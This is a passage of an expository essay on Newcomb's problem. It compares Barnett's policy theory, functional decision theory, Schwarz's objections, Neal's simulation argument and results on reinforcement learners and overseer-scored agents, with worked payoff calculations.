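The sum runs over outcomes o, Cr is the agent's credence, and U is her utility. do(…) means setting a variable by intervention and tracing only its effects. The policy πₐ is being the kind of agent that takes act a in this problem. Setting the act doesn't change the prediction, so it favours two-boxing. One-boxing is favoured if we set the policy instead, because that also changes the prediction.

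A blackmail case shows how Barnett's theory differs from evidential decision theory. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest psychologist, who knows whether the rumour is true and can predict her perfectly, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would indicate that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. Under Barnett's theory she should refuse, because neither her act nor her policy affects whether there are termites.

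To apply the theory, we need to know when a policy comes into existence. Barnett takes the policy variable to stand for the earliest physical thing that faithfully represents the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. Without this restriction, one might count the initial state of a deterministic universe as the agent's policy, since it settles what she will do.

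The restriction matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that run the same algorithm. Suppose a professor writes the algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a program from it. The writing is the policy of both programs, so choosing a policy affects both, and each program should cooperate. Now suppose the professor only asks the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they independently write the same algorithm. Each program then has its own policy, which does not affect the other's, so each should defect, even though the programs could be identical to those in the first case.

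A program following Barnett's theory would thus take one box even if the predictor had read the whiteboard and made its prediction before either program first ran. The program would take both boxes if the predictor had relied only on facts about the professor from before the algorithm existed.

Barnett says that choosing to one-box means choosing to have been the kind of agent that one-boxes. A causal decision theorist can reply that the kind of agent she was when the predictor examined her is as much in the past as the prediction. If she can't now affect the prediction, it is hard to see how she can affect the kind of agent she was. Barnett's arrows are all causal, but the theory treats a past state as open to choice, so it differs from the theory two-boxers defend.

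### Commitments that were worth making

It is not always wise to behave as though one had made a good commitment. Barnett illustrates this with a problem suggested by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. If she preregistered last year, she gets a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is her credence that she preregistered, signing up is worth

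p × 50 − (1 − p) × 50 = 100p − 50

The best plan would have been to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. But if she probably didn't preregister, she should not sign up now.

Barnett gets this result by distinguishing policies only by what they recommend in the present choice, so they don't include what the agent did last year. If she could choose the policy "preregister and sign up", she would always sign up. Barnett says that the agent's uncertainty about whether she preregistered shows that preregistering lies outside the policy she now controls. That seems right about the gym, but an agent facing Newcomb's boxes is equally uncertain about what the predictor found when it examined her, and Barnett does let her choose what it found.

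The theory also requires the agent to disregard some of what she sees. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, provided he predicted that she would have paid after tails. It lands tails. Causal and evidential decision theorists both keep their $5, since no million is now on offer. If she chooses a policy as though she had not seen the coin, paying is worth

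½ × (−5) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,997.50

and refusing is worth nothing, so she pays. Barnett accepts this result while conceding that there is no compelling argument for it in this particular case. The support comes from another one, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he can tell that she will reward him once she is safely home. A traveller who disregards the fact that she is already home will pay, and so she can honestly promise to.

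### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory grew out of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010, and agents who follow it take one box whatever the date of the prediction. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent's way of deciding implements a fixed mathematical function, which takes beliefs and goals as inputs and gives an act as output. She should ask which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. In Barnett's simplified notation, the value of an act a is

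EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(FDT = a)) × U(o)

where FDT is a variable for the function's output.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same sum, and they would still agree if someone had used one a century before the other. Likewise, a good predictor has a model of how the agent decides, and the model's output matches hers unless something goes wrong. So when she imagines her decision function giving the output "one box", she also imagines the predictor's model giving it, and therefore a box that is probably full.

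The two acts therefore have the same values as under evidential decision theory. These values stay the same if the predictor did its work before her birth, because a function does not come into existence at a particular time. They also stay the same if she can see that the prediction came first. The values depend on the predictor having modelled her way of deciding. If it had instead relied on a birthmark that one-boxers happen to share, she would treat the birthmark as she treats the smoking lesion, and take both boxes.

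In the story of the two students, a program that follows functional decision theory cooperates whether or not the professor wrote out the algorithm, because both programs compute the same function. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 also relies on this kind of logical connection but evaluates whole policies.

Functional decision theory is a rival to causal decision theory rather than a form of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it that way. They count a decision's causal effects among the things that depend on it, along with anything else that depends on the function that produces the decision. The agent therefore no longer evaluates her physical act, and she no longer counts only causal influence.

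### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who will be ruined unless he pays a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will happen to the victim again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But Schwarz concedes that he can't prove this from neutral premises, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational.

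Schwarz also disputes their claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. If we also count how often people are blackmailed, those who refuse may do better over a lifetime. A reader replied that, with a perfect predictor, someone who would refuse would never face the demand, so the first comparison describes an impossible situation. Schwarz answered that he meant predictors that occasionally make mistakes. He prefers to test a theory on a wide range of problems, regardless of how they arose, but admits that he can't prove this is the right test.

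In Schwarz's most distinctive example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. There is no predictor, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "don't", his father would probably have had no children, and the man would not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so according to the theory, he should have children. Schwarz points out that people who follow the theory in this situation have much worse lives than causal decision theorists. Acting as if one had made a commitment before birth can win a million dollars from a predictor who made the prediction that early, but it can also require a sacrifice to secure an existence one already has.

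Agents can also resist blackmail without a new decision theory if they have different desires. A causal decision theorist who would rather ruin himself than give in will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate with her twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz would build agents with such desires for a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks it practically never comes up.

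### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

An agent who follows functional decision theory has to compare the outputs her decision function could give, but a function has only one output for a given input. If hers in fact outputs "one box", then to evaluate two-boxing she must suppose that it outputs "both", which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so she could derive both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would be full. Barnett argues from this that one could justify any act by deriving an arbitrarily good outcome from it.

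She needs another way to work out what would follow, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not give a general one. They regard the gap as technical and point out that people reason sensibly about uncertain mathematics all the time. But someone who is unsure what a sum comes to can consider several answers because, for all she knows, each could be right. If she already knows the answer, it is harder to say what would be true if the sum came to something else.

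Schwarz adds that the agent's credences may no longer obey the laws of probability. If she remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it, she is certain of premises that entail that her supposition is false. It is also unclear whether she should hold the function's outputs for other problems fixed when she supposes a different output for Newcomb's problem. If she doesn't, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

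He asks why the agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This is possible, since such agents exist. It is very close to the supposition Barnett uses, and it avoids the contradiction. But an agent becomes that kind of agent at some point in time, so if we trace only the causal effects from that point, a prediction made before then is again unaffected.

### What happens if everyone's theory changes?

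Sjölander's causal-modelling analysis of June 2026 measures the effect of a decision theory on the prediction. His diagram has a variable for the theory an agent follows, with arrows from it to her act and to the prediction, but no arrow from the act to the prediction. The predictor may also use facts such as age, sex and education, which can influence the theory she follows.

He then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, perhaps through education, to give people the highest average payoff. He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theories use, and that the predictor responds in the same way to any two theories that always recommend the same act. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed causal instead of evidential decision theory. If the predictor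 is accurate enough for evidential decision theorists to one-box, the average payoff under causal decision theory minus the average under evidential decision theory is

x − z × Δ

Causal decision theory therefore does better when Δ is less than x/z, which is 1/1000 with the usual sums. If the predictor remained 90% accurate after the change, Δ would be 0.8 and causal decision theory would do worse by $799,000, which is also what a lock is worth before the examination. If the predictor used only age, sex and education, changing people's theories would not affect the prediction, so Δ would be 0 and causal decision theory would do better by $1,000. The predictor might have had an excellent record before the change, because those facts had been a good guide to which theory people followed.

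Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximises her own expected payoff instead of the average for the population. He proves that it does at least as well as any other theory if people's theories affect their payoffs only through their acts. That condition fails in Newcomb's problem when the predictor responds to the theory itself. Agents who follow personal decision theory take both boxes, and on his assumptions they do exactly as well as causal decision theorists.

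Choosing at random can sometimes earn more than either fixed choice. Suppose that when an agent's policy is to two-box with probability p, the predictor expects two-boxing with probability p². With the usual payoffs, the best policy is to two-box with probability 1/2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing.

Sjölander leaves causal decision theory unchanged, and its followers still take both boxes. His result concerns an earlier choice by someone else, the policy-maker. A policy-maker who is a causal decision theorist could accept every figure, and would teach people to one-box whenever Δ exceeds 1/1000. If the predictor had already examined those people, or had made its forecast before they were born, Δ would be 0 and she would teach them to take both boxes.

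## Does it matter how the predictor works?

A predictor that uses only age, sex and education makes the same forecast for everyone who shares those traits, however they reason. If a predictor instead copied an agent's brain and watched the copy deliberate, its forecast would depend on the reasoning itself. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's accuracy but not its method, and Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers have not considered the problem in concrete terms. He argues that a causal decision theorist should take both boxes if the predictor uses only those traits and one box if it copies the agent's brain, without having committed to either choice beforehand and without changing theories.

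### Sorting people into categories

The first kind of predictor sorts people by observable traits, finds how often people with each combination take one box, and bases its forecasts on those frequencies. Neal's example uses four traits, which give sixteen categories: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. A trait can help with the forecast without influencing the choice. Height probably has little effect on how people reason about boxes, but it correlates with sex, which might make a difference.

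A predictor may have to be adjusted to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category is right about 89% of the two-boxers but only 73% of the one-boxers. If it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 14% of those in the first, it is right about 77% of both.

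The predictor has to lie to learn the frequencies, because people may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act with real money at stake. It must stage fake trials and claim an accuracy it doesn't yet have, then repeat them with different claims until the accuracy it can achieve matches the one it claims. This would be expensive and unethical, but it would need no new technology.

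The psychologists Shafir and Tversky tried something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, though no such program existed. With only about a dollar at stake, 65% took one box. A simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time, though Neal thinks this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

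### What the participant must not know

Prediction from categories can easily violate Neal's requirement that R hold for each participant given everything she knows about herself.

He illustrates the problem with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle on a game show is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, which is the only thing the oracle asked her about. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Her classmates have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box, so she knows how philosophy students choose and can work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty. Taking both boxes is then the right choice under both theories, although the story seems meant to mock her for it.

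Suppose instead that she has just started the course and doesn't know what her fellow students think. Her choice is then evidence of how they choose, and so of what the oracle predicted. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may doubt that she is typical. An oracle could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still do no better than chance on the few with her background.

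Neal calculates what a participant should believe in a range of such cases. His requirement holds exactly if she doesn't know her category, or if she knows it but has no information that sets it apart from the others. It can fail if she knows her category is small. In one example, there are two categories and the predictor's overall accuracy is 70%. A participant who knows she is in the smaller category, which contains a fifth of the population, should give the predictor only a 63% chance of being right about her. That is well above 50.05%, so evidential decision theory still favours taking one box.

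Real people know many things about themselves, and Neal does not claim that his requirement would hold for all of them. He needs only a case that is easy to imagine and involves nothing fantastic.

### The same prediction for everyone

To make the causal argument easier to see, Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor estimates what fraction of a population would take one box, without examining anyone. If the estimate is more than half, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in everyone's opaque box. Otherwise, it leaves all the opaque boxes empty.

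Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and a participant learns that the fraction is either 80% or 20%. She has no idea which, and thinks of herself as a typical Torontonian. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do, and hence that her box is full, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she takes both, the probability that the box is empty is also 0.8. Her evidence is the same as it would be with an individual predictor that is right 80% of the time. One-boxing has an evidential value of $800,000 and two-boxing has one of $201,000, but two-boxing is still causally better by $1,000.

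But one-boxers can no longer defend their choice by saying that they end up richer. Either everyone in Toronto finds a million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Each participant treats her own choice as a sign of what most people do, so she expects to get the million if she takes one box and to miss it if she takes both.

The argument from wealth applies again if we compare several cities. One-boxers would more often live in cities where the boxes are full, and would be richer on average. Neal observes the same of groups of people playing a prisoner's dilemma, but replies that nobody controls which group they belong to. This is the two-boxers' usual reply about unequal opportunities. It is easier to accept when the opportunity depends on one's neighbours than when it depends on one's own way of thinking.

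### The case for taking both boxes

Neal also argues from the smoking lesion. Evidential decision theorists often say that a smoker can notice her craving and infer that she probably has the lesion. Smoking then gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so she may as well smoke. Neal blocks this reply by supposing that everyone craves cigarettes equally and that the lesion affects how people *reason* about whether to smoke, so nothing she notices before deciding reveals whether she has it. He thinks she should still smoke, since abstaining doesn't protect her.

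Suppose she could pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend paying, because she will smoke whatever the result, whereas without the test she will abstain. Neal finds it clearly irrational to pay for information that will lead to the same act either way. The philosopher John Pollock had made a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, with a $500 test for a gene that the predictor uses. Arif Ahmed replied that the test changes the problem, because after it the participant's act is no longer a sign of what is in the box.

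For a more realistic case than a single gene, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. A predictor might do well there using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and a participant could only guess why these correlate with her choice. Neal argues that, whichever causal story is true, she would see that she should take both boxes if she knew it, so she should also take both without knowing it. He suspects that people take one box because they reason less clearly when they don't know which of many possibilities is true.

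Neal's last step again uses dominance reasoning, this time about causal stories instead of the contents of the box, so Ahmed can object to it as he objected to Pollock. Neal also describes his verdicts on the lesion as intuitive judgements. Still, his examples make it harder to dismiss Newcomb's problem as too bizarre for a theory of choice to answer.

### When the predictor simulates the participant

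Neal doubts that sorting people into categories could produce nearly perfect predictions, because some people's choices depend on small accidents, such as a memory that happens to come up or a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation. He argues that to be right 9,999 times in 10,000, the predictor would have to measure a participant's brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and the room she sits in before she begins to deliberate. This is far beyond current technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but he thinks a close one may be possible in principle.

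If the simulation is conscious, it will experience facing two boxes and wondering what to do. A participant who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. The computer scientist Aaronson made this argument in 2005 in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He imagines someone who decides by counting the letters in some words that cross her mind. She gets 27, an odd number, and takes one box. He argues that since anyone could decide this way, a predictor that can reliably forecast this one choice must be able to forecast anything else about her, and so must contain a copy of her. FQxI's *Outside the Box* credits Aaronson and Neal with reaching the idea independently.

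The table shows what the real participant receives, depending on who "you" are and what the other one of you does:

| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real participant will take one box | You are simulated; the real participant will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
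| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if you are real, but one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 if you are simulated, because your choice then causes the predictor to fill the box. Let s be the participant's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she wants the real participant to do well whichever she is. The causal value of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is

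s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

This is positive whenever s is greater than 1/1001. With one real participant and one simulation, Neal sets s at 1/2, so one-boxing is better by $499,500. The evidential advantage is 999,000 × R, or about twice as much when R is close to 1, because it also counts your choice as evidence that the other copy has probably taken one box. FQxI advises participants always to assume that they are the simulation, which is a much stronger assumption than the argument needs.

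The threshold is almost the same as the threshold for binding oneself when the timing of a perfect prediction is uncertain. But the simulated participant can still affect the prediction when she makes her choice, so she doesn't need to bind herself.

Neal sets aside participants who merely suspect that the predictor simulates people, but the threshold is low enough to matter for them too. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor ran an accurate simulation of her, and that if it did, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Then s is 0.005, and taking one box is better by $4,005. If she doesn't know the predictor's method, taking both boxes is better only if she is at least about 99.8% sure that it did not simulate her.

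### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that cannot simulate a participant perfectly might run several simulations and go with the majority. Neal works out the case of three, assuming that the real participant and the simulations each take one box with the same probability p, using independent random draws. At least two of the simulations take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the expected payoff in dollars is

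1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

This is highest when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. A single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the prediction, since the other two outvote it. Compared with always taking one box, the real participant gains about 17 cents on average from the transparent box and loses about 8 cents from the risk that two simulations take both. The net gain is about 8 cents.

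A participant reaches the same probability by causal reasoning from the inside. She has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, but her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better by

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

At p = 0.99983 this is zero, so she is content with either result of her random draw. The policy is therefore ratifiable, because it takes only acts that are best given that she is following it. If p were exactly 1, the other simulations would never disagree and she would do better to take both boxes, so always one-boxing is not ratifiable. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because if every copy expects the others to take both boxes, none of them can change the majority. The real participant then leaves with $1,000.

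### Recovering the policy that was best in advance

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines when this approach lets a causal decision theorist follow the policy that was best in advance, given suitable beliefs about which copy she might be.

They start with a predictor that is only 75% accurate. It tosses a coin, decides at random whether to fill the box if the coin lands heads, and simulates the participant if it lands tails. The participant then has to estimate the probability, s, that she is the simulation. On one view, called halfing, her situation gives her no evidence about the coin, so she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between being the real participant and being the simulation. This makes s 1/4. On another view, called thirding, she divides her credence in proportion to the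 expected number of copies in each position, which makes s 1/3. With the usual sums of money in the boxes, she takes one box on either view.

The choice between thirding and halving matters when the sums are closer. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. In advance, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $650,000. A thirder still takes one box, because a third of $1,000,000 is more than two-thirds of $400,000. A halfer takes both, because a quarter of $1,000,000 is less than three-quarters of $400,000. Cooper and colleagues therefore build on thirding.

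Their main result covers any problem in which the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the participant's policy π. Causal decision theory with these beliefs allows a policy exactly when, for every act a,

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

Here E[u | π] is the payoff expected in advance from someone with policy π, and the derivative measures how it changes as she shifts a little probability towards a. A policy is therefore allowed if no small shift would improve it. The best policy always meets this condition, but bad ones can too. With Neal's three simulations, the condition allows not only the best policy but also always two-boxing, and even the worst policy, which is to take one box about once in 6,000 times. A participant could therefore follow the theory and still miss the million.

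This result does not require an actual simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a participant might identify with anything that behaves as she does, including a forecast in the predictor's mind, and they assign credences accordingly. Their approach resembles functional decision theory, but a participant who reasons this way thinks she controls either her real act or the prediction, not both.

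The result may not hold if the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly at some point, as under Nozick's rule that any randomising empties the box, because there may then be no suitable beliefs. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind causal decision theory rules out the best policy, provided that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being in situations that cannot arise. Even when suitable beliefs exist, they may be strange. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each may have to think that she could be the other, although she can see her own shoes.

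Cooper and colleagues also define "best in advance" by the evidential standard, so one-boxing counts as best even if the predictor relies on a participant's genes, which her commitments could not affect.

### Doubts about the simulated participant

The argument for one-boxing fails if the simulation has no experiences. A participant who is certain of this knows that she is not the simulation, so s is zero. Neal agrees that she should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories. Doubt about whether the simulation has experiences is not enough to defeat the argument, because s needs to be only 1/1001 for the argument to work.

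Accurate prediction may not require such a detailed simulation. A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that a person could base the choice on any feeling or memory she liked. But most people don't decide by something as arbitrary as counting letters. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could just check whether a person knew and accepted it. The predictor would then be sorting people into categories again, and someone who realised this should take both boxes.

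A simulated participant must also care what the real one gets. If she doesn't, the million gives her no reason to take one box, so she should choose as if she were real. For a causal decision theorist, that means taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's and who, for all she knows, may be the real participant. She doesn't need to care much, since at s = 1/2 one-boxing is better if, as a simulation, she values each dollar the real participant gets at more than a tenth of a cent. Still, this is an extra assumption, because the agent in the original problem could be entirely selfish.

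A two-boxer may object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the prediction is not fixed from the participant's point of view. If she is the simulation, nobody has filled the real box yet. Cavalcanti (2009) points out in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that causal decision theory needs an account of which events lie outside the agent's influence. Here, she can influence the contents of the box only if she is simulated. Neal accepts that one may refuse to call this a Newcomb problem, but he would then say that no Newcomb problem can have a nearly perfect predictor.

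He concludes that, on either description, the strong appeal of taking one box against a nearly perfect predictor is not evidence for evidential decision theory, because causal decision theory also recommends taking one box there. This conclusion depends on his claim that only a simulation could be so accurate. It also does not settle the disagreement over less accurate predictors, since many people would take one box at 90% accuracy without supposing that anyone had simulated them.

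## What does an agent learn by repeating what has paid best?

An agent that faces Newcomb's problem many times with a 90% accurate predictor can learn to take one box without any view about how the predictor works. It only has to track what each act has paid and repeat the one that has paid better. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied animal learning, called the tendency to repeat acts that have had good results the law of effect.

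### Keeping an average for each act

The law of effect is easy to turn into a value-based learner, an algorithm that estimates the reward of each act from experience and mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem it stores two numbers, the average payout so far from one-boxing and the average from two-boxing. After each round, it updates the average for the act it took:

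new average = old average + (payout − old average) / n

Here n is the number of times the learner has taken that act, including this one. The average for the other act stays the same, because the learner didn't take it in this round.

The learner sometimes explores by picking an act at random instead of the one with the higher average, because early luck can mislead it. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the learner tries each act once. Two-boxing then has a 19% chance of paying more than one-boxing. If one-boxing paid nothing on that try, a learner that never explored would take both boxes from then on.

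In each round, the predictor makes a new prediction before the learner acts. Suppose the predictor is act-tracking, meaning that its prediction matches the act taken with a set accuracy R, even if the learner chooses at random. Suppose also that no choice affects later rounds. The average payoff from one-boxing then approaches R × 1,000,000, and the average payoff from two-boxing approaches 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. If R is above 0.5005, the learner learns to take one box except when it explores, even though each prediction is made before the act.

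How long this takes depends on R. When R is 0.9, a few dozen rounds are usually enough. When R is 0.51, one-boxing pays only $19,000 more on average, while single payouts can differ by about $1 million. The learner would need roughly 5,500 rounds of each act before the expected gap was twice its standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated such learners with a different story and smaller stakes. An underwater robot must decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. Like two-boxing, leaving the leak is better by 1,000 whatever the prediction, but the evidential calculation favours repairing it if the prediction is accurate more than 75% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that averaged its payouts came to leave the leak when accuracy was below 75% and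 to repair it when accuracy was above 75%. SARSA, a standard algorithm, did much the same but chose more or less at random near the threshold.

Meyer and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which a second robot made repairs with a fixed probability. When each robot received only its own payout, the same algorithms learned to leave the leak, since the second robot was no more likely to make repairs when the learner did. When each robot received the sum of both payouts, the algorithms learned to repair the leak.

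### The same rounds, sorted by contents

The table shows 100 rounds of each act at R = 0.9, assuming that the predictor is right in exactly 90 of each.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 90 rounds at $1,000,000 | 10 rounds at $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-boxing | 10 rounds at $1,001,000 | 90 rounds at $1,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxing has a much higher average payoff. But two-boxing pays $1,000 more among rounds with a full box, and also among rounds with an empty one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because most one-boxing rounds had a full box and most two-boxing rounds had an empty one.

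A learner could reach the causal answer from the same record. Both acts open the opaque box, so the learner can tell from each payout whether the box was full. It can then average each act's payouts separately for full and empty boxes. Taking both boxes pays more in either case, so a learner that compares the acts this way will take both.

The learner can also average across the groups to get one figure for each act, weighting each group by its overall frequency. Half of the 200 boxes were full, so one-boxing comes to $500,000 and two-boxing to $501,000. These are the causal values when p, the credence that the box is full, is 0.5. Once the learner two-boxes regularly, about a tenth of its boxes will be full, and the figures will fall to $100,000 and $101,000. Two-boxing will still look better by $1,000, though the learner now earns $799,000 less per round than one that ignores the contents.

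The learner needs a reason to sort the rounds by the opaque box's contents. If it sorted them by whether the predictor was right, one-boxing would do better in the rounds where the predictor was right and two-boxing in the rest, so neither act would dominate. Comparing rounds with the same contents makes sense if the learner knows that its act doesn't affect the contents, but it can't learn that from the payouts alone.

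A randomised experiment wouldn't reveal it either. Scientists often assign treatments at random because this normally breaks the link between the treatment and other causes of the result. Suppose the learner tosses a coin in every round to decide what to take. An act-tracking predictor foresees the toss, so the averages are still $900,000 and $101,000. A learner that knew only the results of its own trials could reasonably conclude that leaving the transparent box behind puts money in the opaque one. A causal decision theorist rejects that conclusion because she knows the opaque box was filled before the choice.

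### Why the averages lead to evidential decision theory

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, states that an agent facing a series of Newcomb-like problems behaves as evidential decision theory recommends if it always does what has preceded high rewards in similar problems. He calls this general result trivial to prove, but says that people often find it surprising.

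To see why it holds, consider what goes into an act's average payout. Each possible state of the box contributes its payoff, multiplied by the fraction of that act's rounds in which the box was in that state. With enough rounds, this fraction approaches the conditional probability of the contents given the act, so the average approaches

Σ P(contents | act) × payoff(act, contents)

This is the act's evidential value. In the table, 90 of the 100 one-boxing rounds had a full box, so the million has a weight of 0.9. In the causal value, the weight is the unconditional probability P(contents), which is the same for both acts.

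An agent can also learn from rounds that others play. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), one can watch similar agents in the same problem, record what they observed, chose and received, and so estimate the quantity that evidential decision theory uses. Someone who faces Newcomb's problem only once could learn from such a record. Neal likewise defines the predictor's accuracy by how often an outside observer would have found it right in past episodes. But other people's results may be a poor guide to an agent's own unless that accuracy also holds for her given everything she knows about herself.

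Oesterheld is interested in the law of effect partly because decision theories may seem untestable. A two-boxer says that someone who took one box would have had $1,000 more if he had taken both, but nobody can replay the round to check. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what a rational agent would do. The law of effect avoids this problem because it uses only the payouts of acts that the agent actually took.

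It does not follow that evidential decision theory is correct. A two-boxer can deny that the higher average shows which act has worked better, since two-boxing would have paid more in every round where the agent one-boxed. This relies on only a modest counterfactual, that a box already holding a million would still have held it if the agent had also taken the other box.

The law of effect can also lead to the losses that critics blame on evidential decision theory. In Barnett's blackmail case, the psychologist sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Suppose the case repeats, each time with an independent 1% chance of termites that do $1,000,000 of damage. In the rounds with a letter, the agent loses $1,000 whenever she pays and $1,000,000 whenever she refuses. A learner that compares these averages will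 pay.

Yet paying has no effect on whether there are termites. An agent who always pays loses $10,990 per round on average, of which $990 goes to the psychologist, and one who always refuses loses $10,000. A learner would discover that refusing loses less if it tried each rule for many rounds and averaged its losses over all the rounds, including those without a letter. What it learns depends on whether it compares acts after the letter has arrived or rules adopted beforehand.

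### Judging a learner without counterfactuals

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for learners with limited computing power. The standard does not refer to the rewards that untaken acts would have brought. In each round, the agent chooses an act and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward for it.

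The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by taking the action it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predicted rewards by a total that grows without limit.

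Suppose such an agent faces a perfect predictor, and one of its hypotheses is that taking one box earns $1,000,000. Every test confirms this, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, its estimates must be at least $1,000,000, and it must earn that much on average. Two-boxing earns $1,000, so the agent takes one box in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The standard concerns only the reward in the current round, so the agent is not trying to influence later predictions.

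Research on repeated choice usually judges a learner instead by its regret, which is how far its total falls short of what the best single option would have paid. This assumes that the untaken options would also have paid definite amounts. In Newcomb's problem, we can work out what the untaken act would have paid with the box's contents unchanged. Someone who always takes one box then has a regret of $1,000 per round, and someone who always takes both has none. A learner that minimises regret will therefore take both boxes and earn $101,000 per round at R = 0.9.

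Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can require minimising the rewards one actually obtains. A causal decision theorist will answer that the learner with no regret got everything available to it. This is the old dispute about wealth, applied to how a learner should be scored.

### When an overseer computes the reward

So far, the learner's reward has been the money in the boxes. In practice, a person or another program often scores what an agent did. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) shows that this overseer's scoring can determine which decision theory the agent's behaviour follows. He considers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and wants the highest score. The overseer bases the score on how much money it thinks the act brought in.

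If the overseer sees the money before giving the score, it doesn't have to estimate the payoff, so the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. A causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one.

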